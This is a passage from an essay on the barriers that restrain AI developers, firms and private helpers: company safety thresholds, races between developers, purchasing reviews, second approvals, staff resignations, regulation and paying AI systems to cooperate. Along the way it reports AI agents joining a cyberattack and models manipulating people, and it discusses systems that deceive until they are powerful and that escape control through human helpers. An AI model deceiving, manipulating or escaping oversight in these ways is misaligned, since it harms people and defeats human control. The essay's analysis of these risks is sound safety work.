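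Faster research leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives, though it is not itself a harmful capability. Anthropic has also written that AI able to build its own successors without human help might increase the risk of people losing control. So Anthropic knows of a danger and continues anyway, which the labour studies could not have shown. This doesn't show that Anthropic would release a model it believed to be dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low.

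In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold.

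A company under competitive pressure has a reason to prefer "less than two" to "about two", but it might also have been trying to report an uncertain number accurately. Anthropic did give METR access and allow it to publish its criticisms. The episode shows how much a safety threshold depends on the judgment of the company applying it.

### Are developers trapped in a race?

A developer may want to slow down but refuse to do so alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators but will do the rest of what it proposes for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. On this reading, it also expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn. Mowshowitz is a critic of the industry, and companies often tell investors that they must keep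 up with competitors. Still, if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a developer that waits gives up revenue and makes the world only slightly safer.

An agreement to slow down could change this, but rivals who agree to limit what they sell may break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

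Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives wary of discussing a joint delay, although companies can test their own models more carefully without consulting anyone. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators about what companies may discuss.

Karnofsky doesn't think developers are trapped. In July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that too many of them don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and this view makes working there easier to justify, though it could still be right.

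His argument isn't very reassuring. If most developers are racing because they want to, an agreement would not be enough to stop them, and he thinks only government rules that apply to everyone could make the risk low. The public calls for a slowdown in 2026 count somewhat against his description. If the leaders who made them were sincere, several developers would slow down provided the others did too, which is the kind of coordination problem he denied. But a chief executive gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown while nobody else agrees to one, so the calls are weak evidence of what these companies would do.

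### What holds firms back

Unsafe products can be very expensive for the companies that sell them. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise had other problems, but its competitors could see what one serious accident might cost.

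Large AI developers have even more to lose. In the two-model example, a company worth $500 million chose the dangerous model. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the $10 billion, so it would count the full $10 million of expected damage and choose the safe model. Liability therefore works best when the company is rich and the disaster is moderate. It is a weak deterrent for small companies, and for any company if the disaster would be too large to pay for or would leave no court to enforce payment. Insurance could normally help, since insurers charge more for dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

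Companies also respond to embarrassment when the remedy is cheap. Karnofsky gives the example of campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy, who persuaded many food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, sometimes with just a handful of protesters. He estimates that companies kept at least half of the pledges. He thinks AI companies would respond to similar pressure by adopting safety measures, if the measures didn't make them lose the race. By the same reasoning, concern for their reputation would do much less to make them accept a long delay.

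Another restraint is that developers have to solve part of the safety problem to sell anything, because nobody wants to buy a system that ignores instructions or takes resources it wasn't given. Carlsmith calls this a bottleneck on usefulness. Small accidents could also be warning shots that lead people to correct the problem before a larger accident. Both restraints depend on the system misbehaving where people can see it. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the customer's tests and cause no early accidents, which is why Carlsmith lists deception as a risk factor.

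Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most optimistic account of these restraints in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, giving companies and regulators time to adapt. They also think that poorly controlled AI will usually be too unreliable to make business sense, and that people's work will increasingly consist of directing and supervising AI.

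The labour studies mostly fit this picture of ordinary firms. Even at Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, only a minority of workers used one every day, and most of the firms that cut jobs in anticipation of AI can still change course. The picture fits AI developers much less well. They use their newest models themselves, often before anyone outside the company has seen them, so they don't have to wait for customers to reorganise.

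## How strong are the organisational barriers?

Organisational barriers usually delay a firm's use of AI rather than prevent it. Most exist to control spending, protect data and catch mistakes, and few test whether an AI system could do serious harm. They work best when someone who gains nothing from an action must agree to it, but a private helper acting alone needs nobody's agreement.

### Purchasing review

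Large firms block unapproved software on company computers, so a new AI tool has to go through the purchasing process that Raymond and Dillon used in their Copilot study. Legal, security and purchasing staff vet the supplier, check that it will protect the firm's code and customer data, and negotiate the price. A manager who wants the tool before the next regular contract review must also write a separate business case, wait for legal and security reviews, and find the money.

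This stops an enthusiastic employee but only slows the firm. Before their review, about 4% of the firms that had not yet bought GitHub Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Even at a steady 4% a month, about 39% of firms would buy it within a year. By mid-2025, two and a half years after the launch, 62% had bought it. Some of the rest may have rejected Copilot as unsafe, but others may not have wanted it.

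The review also doesn't check for harmful capabilities. A model could come from a reputable supplier, keep customer data private and still be able to break into a power grid. After approving Copilot, firms generally bought licences for most of their technical staff.

Approving one AI product can also let in later ones. Raymond and Dillon note that AI companies routinely sell upgrades and new tools through existing contracts. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, has grown to include Codex, a coding agent. A firm that approved a chatbot in 2024 might therefore get an agent without a full new review, unless its security staff ask for one.

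### Why slow adoption is a poor sign of caution

Large firms have the most elaborate reviews, yet they are more likely to adopt AI. Chatterji and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or did the study as contractors, linked ChatGPT Enterprise records to the financial accounts of US public companies. The companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than the others, and spent more on research and administration. A big firm's budget and interest in AI seem to outweigh the trouble of getting approval.

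Use can grow quickly after a firm approves an AI tool. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose almost fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025, so about half the growth came from firms that had already completed their purchasing review.

Differences between countries are even wider. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, but the share ranged from under 3% to about 25% across countries. These levels are now out of date. In the United States, the share rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

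Much of the unevenness in AI use has little to do with safety. Workers in jobs that AI could help with were more likely to use it if they had a degree, did abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size made no clear difference to this pattern. Henseke also cites Danish research in which people who didn't use chatbots most often said they needed training, a barrier that lasts only until somebody provides it. Employers' restrictions were another leading reason.

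### Staff who use AI without approval

An employee can avoid a purchasing review by opening a personal chatbot account. Henseke points out that workers can get AI tools without going through their employer, and says his results fit a 2026 German study by Arntz and colleagues that found informal, worker-led adoption. Many employers may have no rule against informal use.

Company records don't capture this behaviour. Chatterji and colleagues could not see personal accounts, and Raymond and Dillon counted only licences that firms had bought. Both studies therefore understate how much staff use AI, and neither can show how often staff break a rule.

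A personal chatbot account usually gives an AI system little access to the firm. An employee might paste a confidential contract into the chatbot, which could be a serious privacy breach, but the chatbot can't make payments or change the firm's files. The risk is much greater if the employee connects an agent to a work account. The agent would be using a valid login, so the firm's systems might treat everything it did as the employee's own work.

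### Access limits and second approvals

Firms can also limit the damage from a tool they have already adopted. Before a large company releases new code, colleagues review it, software tests it and scans it for security flaws, and somebody approves it. The company also restricts who can change live systems and logs each change, according to Raymond and Dillon. These controls can stop one careless or dishonest employee, and they can also stop an AI agent if the firm gives it its own narrow permissions.

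A second approval helps most when the second person checks the change independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous changes. If two reviewers check independently, both will miss only 1%. If the second reviewer approves half of all changes unread because a colleague has already looked, 5.5% of dangerous changes get through. Reviewers are more tempted to do this when AI produces far more work than they have time to read.

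Access limits failed at two leading AI developers in the summer of 2026. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that both companies paused some testing while they added monitoring and safeguards.

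An insurance company wouldn't normally ask its AI to practise hacking, so the limits it sets on the AI have less to withstand. But it also has fewer people who would know how to spot an agent that keeps trying to get around those limits.

### Refusing, speaking out and resigning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

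Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. His warning was about incentives. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

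In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or add safeguards. Huamani reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

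David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a few weeks later. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

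Robinson's main criticism was that OpenAI learns by trial and error. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Trial and error is a poor way to manage a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, even if it can be a sensible way to fix a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice.

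Some employees object to a single decision. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over how the company handled a partnership with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). An objection this specific is easier for a company to act on, but the company can also carry on without the person who made it.

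Speaking out also carries risks for employees who stay. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's resignation, and the researchers may not have been whistleblowers. Even so, colleagues who saw them dismissed might hesitate to share a concern with an outsider.

### Do resignations help?

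Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who led the International AI Safety Report, calls on safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of getting the next model ready for release.

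Bengio also wants to hire some of these people. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in their leaving, but LawZero also gives people who leave somewhere to continue their work.

The writer Scott Alexander, by contrast, opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) as a strategy for staff who think their company is endangering the world. He wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer and release it as late as they can. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) replies that people who openly want their own side to dominate have effectively the same plan, since both groups speed up AI development because they trust themselves more than their rivals. *Scott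 Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

Resignations can weaken a company's internal checks because the people most likely to object are also the most likely to leave. In a hypothetical team of 20, five people each have a 40% chance of objecting to a dangerous order and the other 15 each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 94%. If the five leave and the company replaces them with people like the other 15, that chance falls to 33%.

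OpenAI has lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It has also repeatedly closed or reorganised its safety teams. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's compute, and disbanded a successor in February 2026. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) adds the Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, to the list. Safety staff may have more influence inside research and product teams than in a separate unit, but they may also find it harder to oppose the managers they report to.

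But a resignation can reach people whom an internal objection never would. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In the following days, public attention to AI risk surged and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It is much less clear that his resignation delayed any model. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, and there are no reports that it stopped because of him.

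Staff can apply pressure without resigning. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning and kept their jobs. Earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated what their models had done.

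Staff departures may be most useful when they strengthen outside checks on AI developers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join the evaluators at METR. Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report serious incidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety plans against minimum standards. Someone who knows how a developer works can help an assessor ask better questions, although the developer still decides how much the assessor sees.

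More safety researchers could move in this direction. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that funding, status and career prospects draw people towards cooperating with the leading companies and away from criticising them. He thinks a mixture of inside influence and outside pressure would work best. The resignations of 2026 fit that view, because they have strengthened outside pressure but probably left OpenAI in particular with fewer people who would object from within.

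### Identity checks, frozen accounts and liability

Identity checks work best against an AI system acting without a human helper, since a person with genuine identity documents passes them easily. Some people may be willing to sell the verified accounts they obtain, as the applications for the verified-account job on RentAHuman suggest.

The law requires banks to identify their customers. Companies that rent out servers are freer to choose their own checks, so if one company turns a helper away, they can try another. Even a strict identity check doesn't reveal that a customer plans to run an AI system for someone else, or for the system itself.

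The authorities can stop a helper they already suspect by freezing the helper's account. A freeze can't recover money the helper has spent on servers, and it may not work on a cryptocurrency wallet. In those cases, the authorities would need a court order against the hosting company, and would first have to identify that company.

Liability is an even weaker deterrent for a private helper than for a small company. A person with $50,000 in savings has little to lose in a lawsuit over $10 billion of damage, so the threat of prison matters more, provided the helper knows about the crime and thinks the authorities might find out.

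### Which rules are binding?

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Their promise follows from an accord they signed with President Trump in September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary (*What's In A Name?*, 2026).

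The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have their auditors. Until then, a company could keep its promise even if its audit was superficial. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client. OpenAI's record shows that a company can announce a safety team and close it within a year or two.

Some rules are binding. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to get permission before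 training a model.

Anthropic can abandon its scaling policy, just as an ordinary firm can abandon its purchasing rules. But companies have some reason to keep public promises, because breaking one may anger customers or lead investors to say they were misled.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Another proposal is for developers to offer an AI system money or compute in return for cooperation, such as revealing goals that its developer did not intend. A system that could achieve some of its goals lawfully would have less reason to escape and recruit human helpers.

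The price depends on the system's attitude to risk. Suppose a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values every extra dollar equally, the developer would have to offer it more than half the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. One way to write this is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *u* is how much the system values having wealth *w* in dollars, and *α* measures its aversion to risk. However rich the system becomes, *u* never exceeds 1. With *α* at 0.01, a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth about 0.5.

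Now suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of *x* dollars if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which is true once *x* reaches about $394. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about ten cents a day. If *α* is only 0.000001, the offer must be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

The larger sum could create another problem by helping a system operate independently. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run. Ten cents would run it for six minutes, while a thousand dollars would run about 40 such agents for a day. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests vetting what the systems buy, which would add another organisational barrier that somebody has to maintain.

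The main objection is that an AI system may not believe the offer. Developers often place models in invented situations to see how they behave, so a model has good reason to suspect that a deal is another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a proposal that companies mark genuine offers with a label they never use falsely, and compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. Small payments are also more believable than enormous ones, but they won't work on a system that is more confident of winning than of being paid.

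It is also unclear what AI systems want, if anything. In an experiment that Transformer describes, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, with up to $4,000 going to causes of its choice. The model accepted the offer more than 75% of the time. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to raise its objection with Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. Payment might even encourage misbehaviour if a system learned that it could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

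### Firms and individuals compared

| Helper | Typical gain | Barriers faced | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Lower costs or more output | Purchasing review, access limits, second approvals, liability | Reviewers check the supplier and the contract, not what the model could do |
| Small firm | The same, with less money to spare | The owner's judgment and the supplier's terms | One person may choose, approve and install the system |
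| AI developer | Faster research, revenue, a lead over rivals | Its own safety policy, staff who object, outside assessors, some binding law | The company judges its own thresholds and controls what outsiders see |
| Private individual | A fee, a share of profits, or satisfying a curiosity or conviction | Identity checks, criminal law, conscience | A real person passes the checks and needs nobody's approval |

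The barriers inside a large firm work by requiring several people to agree. Suppose one employee in a hundred would approve a dangerous request. If the firm assigns two approvers at random and they decide independently, both would approve about one request in 10,000. An AI system that made the same request to 10,000 equally willing private individuals would find about a hundred helpers, because each can decide alone.

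A firm's barriers do affect an individual who needs something the firm owns. An engineer who wanted to smuggle out a model's weights would have to get past access limits, logs and colleagues. But much of what a private helper needs is already public or for sale. Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal on a model that anyone could download, and anyone can run Automaton's free software, so neither required approval from a purchasing department.

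That leaves the companies that sell compute or handle payments as the main organisations that could stop a private helper. They may notice an order for thousands of chips, as Nvidia once did, but one rented server that someone pays for on time looks like any other customer's.
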